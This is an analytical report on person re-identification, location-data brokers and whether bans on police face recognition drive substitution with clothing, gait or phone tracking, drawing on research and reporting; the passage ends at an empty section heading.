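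Body shape seems to help a good deal. *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three re-identification networks on about 705,000 images of 2,077 people from the BRIAR programme. It estimated mutual information, meaning how much knowing someone's template reduces uncertainty about a trait such as gender. Of the four attributes measured, body mass index (weight relative to height) had the strongest link to the finished templates in all three networks. In one network the estimate rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the last. The templates were also linked to gender, though only weakly in the most accurate network. Nobody had trained the networks to record either trait. But people change clothes between BRIAR's recordings, which pushes a network to rely on the body, so a product trained on people in unchanged clothes might rely more on the clothes.

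A whole-body template can also include the face. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, trained four networks on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. Covering the faces with black boxes made the networks less accurate on most measures. The networks could also recognise people to some extent from cropped faces alone, although they had no separate training on faces. With good photographs, they were much worse than a dedicated face recognition network at finding the right person in a list. Still, a police force that had given up face recognition could be using software that relies partly on faces, and the vendor might not know.

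Removing people from the training data doesn't stop software from finding them in video. Nguyen and colleagues studied software that finds every appearance of a particular object, such as one car, in a collection of video. They trained it on footage without people and tested it on people. Their measure, mean average precision, reaches 100 per cent when every picture of the right person ranks above all the others. One network scored 86.8 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent when the training footage included people. It had started from a general model that was almost certainly trained on pictures of people, but a version that the team trained from scratch still scored 78.4 per cent.

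Those scores come from online videos. On low-resolution images more like security footage, they fell to 33.8 and 19.6 per cent. Clothes probably account for much of the accuracy on these images, because the better network still scored 25.6 per cent using only upper clothing and 18.5 per cent using only bags. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that such templates meet the EU's definition of biometric data, since clothes and build are neither stable nor unique.

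Leaving people out of the searchable index and training the network to give dissimilar templates to pictures of the same person provided a partial remedy. These changes reduced the score for people to 1.7 per cent on the online videos. The score for other objects fell from 89.9 to 82 per cent.

A vendor could learn more about its templates by asking volunteers to swap outfits and checking whether the software follows the person or the clothes. Without such a test, the vendor has little basis for calling the templates non-biometric.

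### Why a vague description can be enough

Suppose a witness describes a robber as a bald man with a red jacket and a rucksack, and police search video of a district where 5,000 people are out. With invented frequencies, half of these people are male, 1 in 50 wears a red jacket, 1 in 10 carries a rucksack and 1 in 10 is bald. If the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the expected number of people who fit by chance is

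5,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.5.

None of the traits is rare on its own: 100 people have red jackets and 500 are bald. Together, however, they describe only 1 person in 10,000. If the robber is in the district, the chance that none of the other 4,999 people fits is

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,999, or about 61 per cent.

The same description is worth more in a smaller crowd and much less in a city.

| People in the area | Others expected to fit by chance | Chance that nobody else fits |
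|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500,000 | 50 | Practically zero |

*The theoretical limits of biometry* (Candel, 2023) relates population size to the number of independent bits of information needed to tell everyone apart. Each bit halves the group of possible people. Picking one person out of 5,000 takes at least 12.3 bits, and the robber's description supplies 13.3. Picking one person out of the world's population would take about 33 bits.

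A search that finds only one match can still identify the wrong person. Suppose there is an even chance that the robber left before the period that police search. If he stayed, the search finds exactly one person 61 per cent of the time. If he left, it still finds exactly one person, who is innocent, about 30 per cent of the time. A single match is therefore the robber only about two times in three. *Forensic identification* (2012) shows that enlarging a database can make a unique match either stronger or weaker evidence, because a larger database is more likely to include the culprit but also includes more people who happen to fit.

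The independence assumption fails in this example. Almost all bald people are men, so "male" adds almost nothing to "bald", and the expected number of chance matches is about 1 instead of 0.5. Clothing also depends on the occasion. If the local football team plays in red and half the district is wearing red for a match, the original calculation gives 12.5 people instead of 0.5. Dependence can also make matches rarer, since people wear a hard hat with a ball gown less often than multiplying the two frequencies would suggest.

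The software also makes mistakes. Poor street lighting, for example, can make a red jacket look brown. If the software gets each of the four labels right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will describe the robber correctly in only about 66 per cent (0.9^4) of his appearances. But an officer who finds him on one camera can switch to re-identification and follow him from there.

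### From a track to a name

The video so far shows where the robber went but not who he is. If he gets into a car, police may be able to identify him with a number-plate reader, which photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and stores the text with the time and place. Police can then look up the car's registered keeper. Norfolk, Virginia, had 172 such cameras by 2024, and Biometric Update reports that local police conceded it was difficult to drive any distance without passing one. However, the keeper may not be the driver, and the software can misread a plate, as it did Denise Green's in San Francisco.

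A person may also be followed through their phone. Most phones have an advertising identifier, a code that lets different apps and advertisers recognise the same device. When an app shows an advertisement, companies may bid for the space in a split-second auction that sends data about the user to dozens of them. Apps can also pass on the phone's location, which brokers resell. *Inside Fog Data Science* (Cyphers, 2022) reported that one broker sold location data about individuals, taken from thousands of apps, to police. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* (Cox, 2026) described an internal document showing that US Customs and Border Protection had used location data from the advertising industry.

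Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc*, published in April 2026 by a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates Webloc, a product that makes such data searchable. A Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, *Penlink 的廣告定位監控系統 Webloc 與各國客戶* (2026), describes the sales and contract documents behind the report. In 2021 the seller offered records on up to 500 million devices, updated every 4 to 24 hours. An analyst can draw a boundary on a map and list the devices that were inside it, or find devices that were in two or more places. From a heat map of where a device spends its days and nights, the analyst can infer the owner's likely workplace and home.

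Video and phone records are therefore more useful together. Police who have seen the robber in a square at 2.05 and at a station at 2.40 could search for devices that were near both places at those times, and see where any match spends the night. This won't work if his phone isn't in the data or didn't send its location then. Citizen Lab couldn't assess how complete or accurate the data now are. Penlink, the American company that sells Webloc, replied that Citizen Lab's report seemed to rely on incorrect information, some of it about practices Penlink had since dropped. It also said its suppliers obtain users' consent, but the researchers couldn't verify this.

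Confirmed customers include US immigration enforcement, the Texas state police and several city police departments. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has since identified more customers in countries including the UK, Germany and Singapore.

A location record can identify someone even without a device identifier. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million. Someone could collect such points from a person's social media posts. The mathematically guaranteed minimum was 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five.

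Other laws restrict part of this trade. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to back a federal regulator's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. That case concerned phone companies, whereas Webloc's data come from apps and advertising.

### Adding faces to an existing archive

Flock's chief executive has promised not to add face recognition to the company's devices. Koebler reported in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (September 2026) that another company, VIDIZMO, was offering to apply it to the footage afterwards. In May, a VIDIZMO salesperson had written to a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, about a platform that would combine Flock data with body-camera video and let investigators search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". Police would export the Flock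 clips themselves, and Flock was not involved.

VIDIZMO was advertising something it had not finished. Its chief executive told Koebler that the company had not yet built the export tool or run face recognition on Flock footage, and Johnson City police said they had not taken a call with the company. Many plate-reader pictures show only the back of a car, so the plan would work better with Flock's video cameras. But VIDIZMO already sells face recognition software, which can work on any sufficiently clear picture of a face, whatever the camera was installed for.

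An archive that contains no biometric data when police record it can later become a source of face templates, without any new recording. Flock deletes its data after seven days by default, but that doesn't remove copies that police have already exported. Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026) reports VIDIZMO's assurance that officers would need a case number and that the system would log their actions. Those safeguards might limit misuse, but the archive could still be used to identify people by their faces.

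A city that assesses cameras only when it buys them would miss this change. San Francisco's ban would cover it, because the ban applies when a department uses face recognition, no matter which camera recorded the face.

### What makes a marker identifying

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to predict how well an identification method will work in a larger group. They start from sets of people whom the method can't tell apart. If four people fit the same description, each has a 25 per cent chance of being correctly identified. In one illustration, a method identifies 99 per cent of people correctly in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000. They predict that it would identify about 21 per cent correctly in a group of 10,000. When they tested such predictions on groups ten times larger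 than those they had measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points.

Whether a marker identifies someone therefore depends on the marker, the crowd and the available records. A red jacket may pick out one man in a village but thousands at a football match. A phone's advertising identifier doesn't identify anyone until somebody has a record of where the phone is at night. A definition based only on the marker will misjudge such cases. The Illinois Act, for example, excludes physical descriptions no matter how small the crowd is.

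## Have bans on face recognition shifted police to other methods?

Some police officers have got round bans on face recognition, but in the best-documented cases they did it by having someone else run the face search. The evidence that bans push police towards other signals is weaker, and much of it concerns one product, Track, which the American company Veritone sells for finding people in video by their general appearance.

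### A tool for when faces are off limits

In MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea behind Track was to find a way to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that Track also works when a face is hidden.

An investigator can search by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and Track assembles a timeline of the person's appearances across cameras. The footage can come from body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents' doorbells. The software uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search by it.

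Track had 400 customers in May 2025, including police departments and universities. MIT Technology Review reports that US attorneys (federal prosecutors) began using it in August 2024, but Veritone's announcement shows only that they were authorised to do so.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Track was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people on a large scale. His colleague Nathan Wessler said that following someone through stored video by the boots, coat and backpack they wear all winter would be "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Wessler also expected police to start searching footage they would once have ignored because it showed no clear faces.

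Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video, not a general surveillance tool. That description fits a detective searching forty hours of footage from one robbery, but it fits less well with a company release on vehicle tracking, in which Veritone suggested using Track for "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests".

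Veritone also promises tracking "without using biometric data" on its current product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*. On an earlier page, it described Track as "capable of uniquely identifying persons" without personal information, and said this kept customers in compliance with privacy laws. These claims are hard to reconcile, because unique identification is central to the GDPR's definition of biometric data.

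Veritone has kept growing since then. In June 2026 it reported 21 new state, local and education customers for the first quarter, and in September Veritone (2026) announced its approval as one of twelve suppliers on a British purchasing framework worth £960 million over eight years. Both announcements cover the company's products in general and give no separate figure for Track. Steelberg predicted in 2025 that Track would work on live video within a year, but Intel's July brochure, *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), still describes a tool for recorded video.

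Steelberg said that several ongoing court cases included evidence from Track but would not name them. San Francisco's ban doesn't cover searches by clothing and build, but MIT Technology Review found it unclear whether any place with a ban was using Track. This leaves a large gap in the argument that bans have shifted police to other methods, because it requires an example of police who lost face recognition and bought something else.

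### Asking the police next door

Despite local bans on face recognition, officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, asked other agencies to run face searches for them, according to documents obtained by MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter.

| City | Documented searches | Who ran them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | At least 5 requests, in 2020 and 2021 | A regional intelligence centre and a neighbouring police department | No matches |
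| Austin | At least 13 sets of results, from May 2022 to January 2024 | Police in Leander, a suburb | Apparent matches in some cases |

Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the thirteen searches. For the rest, it wasn't clear whether anyone had asked. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, and one Leander officer ran most of the searches. His name circulated among Austin detectives, one of whom wrote to him that "our Robbery Unit" had recommended him.

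San Francisco's ordinance already forbids such requests, and Austin's resolution forbids city employees to use even "information obtained" from face recognition, with exceptions for imminent danger. Both police departments said that nobody had authorised the searches. The rules lacked enforcement. San Francisco's police department faced no consequences from the city and declined to say whether it had disciplined anyone. A better definition of biometric data would have made no difference, because the officers were using the method that the rules named.

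Thirteen searches in twenty months is about one every seven weeks, which isn't many for a large city. The true number could be higher, since police rarely mention face recognition in their reports and most prosecutors don't have to tell defendants about it. MacMillan doesn't give the number of searches before the bans, so nobody can tell whether the officers replaced most of their old searches or only a few. Both bans may well have prevented far more searches than they displaced.

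Unsolicited tips are harder to control. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly sent pictures of suspects to other forces, which might run a face search and send back a name. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but the head of the regional intelligence centre confirmed that his analysts always pass on a lead when they find one. San Francisco's exception for unrequested results can allow this. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup (2021) that police can struggle to trace where a tip came from and whether face recognition produced it.

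The federal government may soon be the outside agency that gives police access to face recognition. *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security plan to issue the technology to local police. A city's ban on use should still apply to a free federal tool. But an officer with the tool on a phone wouldn't need to email a suburban colleague to request a search, and might leave less of a record.

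### A private network in New Orleans

In New Orleans, a private organisation ran face recognition and sent police the results. The city had banned police from using the technology, then relaxed the ban in 2022. Fortune (2025) mentions this reversal and one in Virginia. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), police had been using face recognition for years while it was forbidden.

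New Orleans's 2022 ordinance let police use face recognition to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not to scan the streets. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), officers had to send a still picture to a state centre in Baton Rouge, which reported a match only if at least two trained examiners agreed. Investigators complained that this took too long. By the police's own records, the process had contributed to one arrest since October 2022.

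Meanwhile Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was running more than 200 face recognition cameras on private buildings. When a camera matched someone on Lagarde's watchlist, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Project NOLA says it has played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. Nobody can check that figure, because neither the city nor the organisation publishes a full list. None of the cases appeared in the reports on face recognition that police must give the city council.

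The city's chief prosecutor argued that a tip from Lagarde was no different from a call by a resident who sees a crime from her window. That might be fair if Lagarde had only volunteered information, but police often asked him for footage or for help identifying and finding suspects. A resident also can't compare every passer-by with a list of names.

In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent stills of the thief to Lagarde, who used a clothing search to find earlier video with a better view of the man's face. Face recognition then suggested a name, the detective got a warrant, and Lagarde added the man to the watchlist. A few days later the cameras detected him and alerted police. The clothing search supported face recognition here by producing the picture that the face search needed. A city could therefore be badly wrong to treat buying a clothing search tool as proof that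 its police have moved away from face recognition.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025. Project NOLA's staff kept receiving them and called, texted and emailed police to tell them where wanted people were. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), published that December, Lagarde said he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips. The law professor Ryan Calo worried that such an arrangement would let police avoid the warrant they need to follow someone continuously.

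Lagarde regards his network as more accountable than a government system because building owners can unplug their cameras, but people walking past can neither unplug the cameras nor vote him out.

*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes an ordinance that would have authorised the arrangement. The council delayed its decision, and by December the proposal had failed to advance. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system instead. NPR reports that this plan also stalled, which the ACLU of Louisiana attributes to fears that federal or state agencies would take control of the system. In August 2026, *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, in Current Affairs, described the private cameras as still spreading.

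### What could New York's schools buy instead?

New York State is a clearer case because its school rules narrowed from covering all biometrics to covering only face recognition. In December 2020 the state stopped schools from buying or using any biometric identification, with narrow exceptions for staff. WAMC's *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023) notes that the definition covered physical and behavioural characteristics, including gait.

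In September 2023 the New York State Education Department (2023) replaced this with a ban on face recognition only. The department cited evidence of higher error rates for several groups, including children and people of colour, and found little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. Its order lets each school decide on other biometrics after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The order treats fingerprints as low-risk and describes the concerns about voice and gait as unknown because schools rarely or never used them.

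Many New York school districts were interested in face recognition. Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) cites a survey in which 22 per cent of districts planned to use it and another 54 per cent were open to it, mostly for security. The association represents companies that sell such systems and opposed the ban, but the state conducted the survey.

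The order and the association's article both date from the week of the change, so they don't cover what schools bought afterwards. Purchase records would also need careful reading, because more than 40 districts had used biometrics before 2020, for purposes such as paying for lunch or checking in on the school bus. If those districts went back to fingerprint readers in the canteen, they were resuming a practice the state had interrupted, not replacing cameras that look for banned visitors. Gait recognition at the school gate would be a substitute for those cameras, as would software that tracked an unknown visitor from building to building by clothing.

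### Would police have bought these tools anyway?

Queen Mary University of London traces the technology in Track to Vision Semantics, a company that one of the university's professors founded in 2007. That was twelve years before San Francisco's ban, so bans can't explain why the technology was invented. Veritone acquired it in 2022. The university recommends it when face recognition fails because the light is poor, the resolution is low or the person is looking away. Detectives may have such footage in any city, with or without a ban.

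Bans don't explain most of Track's customers either. By 2024, 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, had voted to prohibit police face recognition, according to a trade association's count cited by MacMillan. Even if the police departments of all those cities and counties had bought Track, they would be only about one in twenty of its 400 customers. Police forces in Vermont and in states with partial limits, such as Maine and Montana, could raise that share, but the 400 also include universities.

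Federal prosecutors also don't fit the theory well, because city and state bans don't bind them and their department has software that works with faces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Veritone aiWARE* (2025) describes a Veritone system that extracts faces, among other things, from evidence. The assessment doesn't list Track among the tools it covers. If prosecutors do use Track, they are probably adding it to face recognition or using it where faces aren't visible.

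Police have similar reasons to want alternatives to reading number plates, even though no one has banned them from doing so. Gacek told StateScoop (2024) that agencies want to follow vehicles by appearance because criminals often remove or change their plates. Police in China and India have also taken an interest in gait recognition without a ban on face recognition prompting them.

A sound test would compare places with and without a ban, before and after it took effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of police forces in both groups had a tool like Track at the start. Some years later, 30 per cent have one where face recognition is banned and 25 per cent where it isn't. The estimated effect of the bans is

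(30 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 5 percentage points.

Three-quarters of the 20-point rise in cities with bans would probably have happened anyway, so data from those cities alone would overstate the bans' effect.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the bans. Cities that ban face recognition are probably more suspicious of surveillance in general, and some, like San Francisco, adopted approval rules for other surveillance technologies in the same ordinance. Those rules could discourage police from buying substitutes even where a ban made them want to switch. Purchase contracts are also weaker evidence than search logs would be, because police can change their methods without buying anything. Flock's customers, for example, can search for people by description with cameras they may have bought to read license plates.

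Even a careful comparison of cities could miss the effect Steelberg described. If bans in a few places persuaded Veritone to develop Track, and the company then sold it everywhere, police forces with and without bans would buy it at similar rates, even though the bans had helped bring it to market. To detect this effect, researchers would need evidence from inside companies, such as when they decided to invest and which customers they had in mind. Steelberg's remark is evidence of this kind, but he had a commercial interest in presenting Track as the answer to a legal problem.

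None of the reporting on Track, Austin, San Francisco or New Orleans makes such a comparison. The claim that bans cause police to adopt other signals therefore rests on a plausible motive, one executive's statement and a product that the bans do not cover.

### When is substitution likely?

Chemical regulation has a well-known example of substitution. Manufacturers used bisphenol A to make the print appear on till receipts until evidence that it could interfere with hormones led to restrictions. Shops still needed receipts, so many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative that did the same job and was fairly easy to adopt. It turned out to have similar hormonal effects.

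Police have also mostly continued to want face recognition after the bans. Austin's detectives still wanted to identify suspects, and New Orleans officers kept taking Lagarde's calls. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that Milwaukee's police were considering giving a software company 2.5 million booking photographs in exchange for access to face searches worth $24,000. A ban would leave less demand for a replacement if it changed what police were trying to do, for example by persuading them not to identify people at protests.

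Whether a close substitute exists depends on the task, and so does the cost of switching.

| Task | Nearest replacement for the force's own face search | What switching takes |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an unknown suspect from a photograph | A neighbouring force's face search | An email |
| Following someone through recorded video | Search by clothing and build | Software that runs on existing footage |
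| Live alerts about wanted people | A private operator's face recognition | An operator with cameras and a watchlist |
| Spotting banned visitors at a school | Gait recognition, which is much less reliable | Recordings of how each banned person walks |

This may explain why the documented workarounds mostly involve faces. A detective can't identify someone from a description of a red jacket, but a colleague in Leander could match a face and send back a name and a photograph the same day. Other signals seem most useful for following people through recorded video, which Track can do without a watchlist or new cameras. If police in cities with bans are switching signals, the evidence is most likely to be in their video searches.

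Substitution can also be partial, and a ban may still leave people better off if the replacement tool is less effective. A force that replaces face searches with clothing searches will probably identify fewer people by name. But a clothing search can return everyone in a district wearing a red jacket, including many people a good face search would have ruled out. A ban could therefore reduce the number of people police identify while increasing the number whose movements they examine.

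## Is the face different enough to need its own rule?

If police and companies can switch to other methods, a rule about faces may regulate the wrong thing. Schneier made this argument in *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point*, published in The New York Times in January 2020, when only a few American cities had bans. He thought the bans were well intentioned but "the wrong way to fight against modern surveillance". The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog had argued since 2018 that the face is so easy to exploit that governments should forbid face recognition outright.

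### Schneier's three steps

Schneier divides mass surveillance into identification, correlation and discrimination. The face is only one way to identify someone. He also lists gait, heartbeats, irises photographed from metres away, credit cards, number plates and the MAC addresses that phones broadcast over Wi-Fi.

Correlation means combining a sighting with other records about the same person, such as purchases, web browsing, messages and income. Data brokers trade in these records. In 2020 Schneier knew of only one American law on the trade. It required brokers in Vermont to register and describe their data in broad terms.

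Discrimination means treating people differently based on their records. Websites already show people different advertisements and credit card offers, and Schneier expected shops to do something similar when a customer walked in. He sees discrimination as the purpose of the whole system.

A ban on face recognition removes one method from the first step and does not affect the other two. If a shopping centre stops comparing faces and starts logging phones, it will build much the same profiles of its customers and make them much the same offers. Schneier also thinks that names matter less than people assume, because an operator only has to recognise the same person again. A single card payment can then attach a name to months of supposedly anonymous records.

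His main example, the MAC address, is dated. In 2020, phones already used random addresses while searching for a network, and current phones usually also use them after joining one. But app location data sold by brokers can serve the same purpose, so his general point doesn't depend on Wi-Fi.

A bigger problem is Schneier's claim that the lack of a comprehensive database of gaits or heartbeats doesn't make those technologies less effective. This is true for a shop that wants to recognise a returning customer, but not for police who have filmed a protest and want to know who was there, because they can't get a name from a gait template alone. Much of the disagreement arises because Schneier was writing mostly about companies, while the campaigners for bans worry most about the police.

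### What is special about a face?

Hartzog's reasons, given in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, are that faces are hard to hide, cameras can capture them from far away and are already on the streets, and databases of names and faces already exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants to ban government use, adds that people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Barrett (2020), in *Ban Facial Recognition Technologies for Children—and for Everyone Else*, points out that covering one's face in public is often illegal.

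Most of these points apply to other signals too. People can't replace their voice or skeleton either, so permanence distinguishes a face from a phone but not from a gait. Street cameras can supply images for gait recognition and clothing searches as easily as for face recognition. A face isn't especially hard to cover, if the law allows it. Selinger and Hartzog's *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) itself reports that masks had pushed the error rates of face recognition software to between 5 and 50 per cent early in the pandemic. It argues more convincingly that a covered face attracts suspicion in a way that gloves don't.

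They also argue that faces are more sensitive than fingerprints because faces reveal emotions as well as identity. This is a weak argument that the face is unusually informative, and their allies at EFF call emotion analysis "pseudoscience". Software that wrongly labels people as angry can still hurt them, but that is a reason to restrict the labelling.

That leaves the databases of named photographs, which gait and Wi-Fi recognition really do lack.

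### A simple rule, passed quickly

Hartzog and Selinger also make a political argument. In an October 2019 op-ed, which Almendron reproduces, they answered critics who asked what would happen when gait recognition became common. They said society couldn't wait years for the Supreme Court to update privacy law, because by then face recognition would be everywhere and governments would want to get their money's worth from it. They added that the law often singles out particular technologies, such as cars, spyware and medical devices.

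The comparison with cars only partly holds. Traffic law applies to motor vehicles generally, so a driver can't escape the speed limit by switching to a motorcycle. But a rule on face recognition can be adopted quickly. In Milwaukee, residents spent three hours commenting on police face recognition at a public hearing in February 2026, and the police chief banned it the next day, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. A similar hearing seems unlikely to produce a rule on correlation. Everyone at the hearing knew what face recognition was, and an auditor can check whether the department has a contract for it. Checking is harder when an officer asks a colleague elsewhere to run a search, as officers in Austin did.

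The two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. Schneier wants rules about when anyone may identify people without their knowledge or consent, and he doesn't defend face recognition. Selinger and Hartzog endorsed a federal bill in 2020 that would have stopped federal agencies from using "other biometric technologies" as well as face recognition. They seem to regard the face as the most urgent case among several.

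### The register behind the face

Selinger and Hartzog cite government figures from around 2020, when the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving-licence and passport pictures, but held only 145 million fingerprint records. The photographs outnumbered the US population, so many people must have appeared more than once. Most had never been arrested and were included because they had applied for a licence or passport. Face recognition turned their pictures into an identity register, although no legislature had voted to create one.

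No comparable register exists for gait, so police may be able to trace where a stranger went from their walk, but usually can't identify them. They may be able to put a name to a clear picture of the stranger's face within minutes, even if no surveillance camera has recorded that person before.

Named photographs are also cheap. Milwaukee's police considered trading booking photographs for face searches, in a deal that valued each photograph at about one cent. Nobody could buy millions of gait recordings labeled with people's names at any price.

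This advantage depends partly on access to photographs. Reason's *San Francisco Facial Recognition Ban Proposed* cites a 2016 report that found 16 states let the FBI compare suspects with their licence photographs, so most states did not. New York City's police compare pictures with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD policy *Facial Recognition* (2026). A legislature could therefore remove much of the advantage by closing the licence database to police searches, without banning the software. It would also have to deal with private collections, because Clearview AI had gathered three billion faces from the internet by 2020.

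Governments can also build registers for other signals. In October 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed collecting biometrics, which could include voice prints and DNA, from applicants for any immigration benefit (Bloomberg Government, *US Plan Requires Biometrics From All Immigration Benefit Seekers*, 2025). The rule would also cover anyone "associated with" an application, at any age, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Collection and Use of Biometrics by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2026). Records in such a register would have names attached from the start, as licence photographs do.

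### How a walk gets a name

Schneier answers the database argument by arguing that an operator doesn't need a national register of gaits, because it can attach names to them one at a time. Suppose the operator of a railway station has gait software but no face recognition, and doesn't know the name of a woman who is a regular passenger.

1. The software stores a template of her walk, labels it "walker 4417", and adds the time and place whenever it sees the same walk again.
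2. On Monday she goes through a ticket gate. In the same minute the gate reads 20 travel cards, each registered to a named person, and one of them is hers.
3. The operator repeats the comparison on Tuesday and Wednesday. Suppose that each of the other 19 passengers has a 1 in 10 chance of going through in the same minute as her on any later day. The expected number of other cards that still fit falls from 19 to 1.9, and then to 0.19.
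4. The operator writes the name on the remaining card beside walker 4417. This also puts a name to every earlier sighting of her.
5. On Saturday she walks past with her face covered and her phone at home, and the software returns her name.

Face recognition could replace the second and third steps with one good picture on the first day. Deleting the face software afterwards would not remove the name from the gait template. Police could also get the name from a phone record or by following her home, as EFF warns they might do with protesters.

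Lu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nowhere to Hide*, tested a version of this linking on one floor of an office building. They put a camera, a microphone and a Wi-Fi receiver in three shared rooms and tried to match phones to faces and voices. For the face test they recorded 123 sessions, averaging two hours each, with 22 volunteers and 35 other people. The receiver picked up about 110,000 different device addresses. The team discarded random addresses, network equipment and devices with weak signals, which left 174.

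The software then grouped similar faces and compared attendance. For each pair of a face and a phone, it calculated

2 × (sessions with both) ÷ (sessions with the face + sessions with the phone).

If a woman attends 6 of 50 sessions and a phone is present for 5 of those and one other, the score is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The formula ignores sessions that both missed, because a phone that never appeared would match her attendance record for 44 of the 50 sessions. Under this formula, that phone scores zero.

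The method paired 16 of the 22 volunteers' faces (72.7 per cent) with the right phones. In a smaller test with voices, it got 15 of 21 right (71.4 per cent). The software needed no names, but anyone in the office who recognised a face would then know whose phone it was. Attendance was surprisingly distinctive, and 50 randomly chosen sessions were enough to tell all 22 volunteers apart.

An office is nearly ideal for this because the same few people come back every day. The team also discarded random addresses, and an attacker who did that today would probably discard most of the phones. The principle should apply to other signals that an operator can record repeatedly in the same place, but it doesn't apply to a stranger who passes once.

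Errors also last longer once a system has linked two signals. A false face match on the street produces one false alert, but a false link puts the wrong name on every later sighting. Even when the link is correct, later identifications depend on the substitute signal, which is usually less accurate than a face. If 95 per cent of the linked names are right and the gait software recognises the right walker 80 per cent of the time, the system gives the right name in about 76 per cent of cases, assuming the errors are independent.

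Custody makes it much easier to link a biometric marker to a person, because the authorities already know who is there. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance* (Kimery, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wants a system that combines voice biometrics and video analysis with detention records to identify detainees and the people they call.

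### The police case against bans

Police leaders generally object to bans for a different reason from Schneier's. They think face recognition works and that bans throw away a useful tool. Milwaukee's police said so when announcing their own ban, in a statement quoted in WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), but decided that public trust mattered more. The Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association's *MCPA Letter of Opposition for House File 3661* (2026) objects that a proposed state ban would apply however serious the crime, including in murder, child exploitation and missing-person cases where investigators have a picture but no name.

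An association of big-city police chiefs favours rules on use. According to Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance*, it recommended that police tell defendants when they have used face recognition, and that they generally not use it live. The British government has also chosen rules on use, but it allows live recognition. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promise a law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, and they credit fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in about six months.

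Those arrests are decent evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The government also mentions a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area, but this is much weaker evidence because the government gives no figure for similar areas without cameras. It also doesn't estimate how many of the 173 people police would have caught anyway.

Hartzog and Selinger don't believe rules on use can work. In an extract published by Stanford CIS, they argue that the most advertised benefits of face recognition require cameras everywhere and loose handling of data, and that consent forms and procedures can't restrain a system so tempting to exploit. This fairly describes live scanning across a city, but not a detective comparing one picture of a murder suspect with booking photographs, which requires no new cameras.

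Police may break rules that limit how they use face recognition. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers treating the software's top match as grounds for arrest, although their departments described matches as only leads. EFF, for which Guariglia writes, would ban police use even if the software were perfectly accurate.

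The police objection to banning face recognition also counts against Schneier's objection. If detectives could easily switch to gait recognition or phone records, they would have little reason to fight a ban. They may exaggerate how much they need face recognition, but they evidently don't expect the alternatives to replace it.

### What a ban can make more expensive

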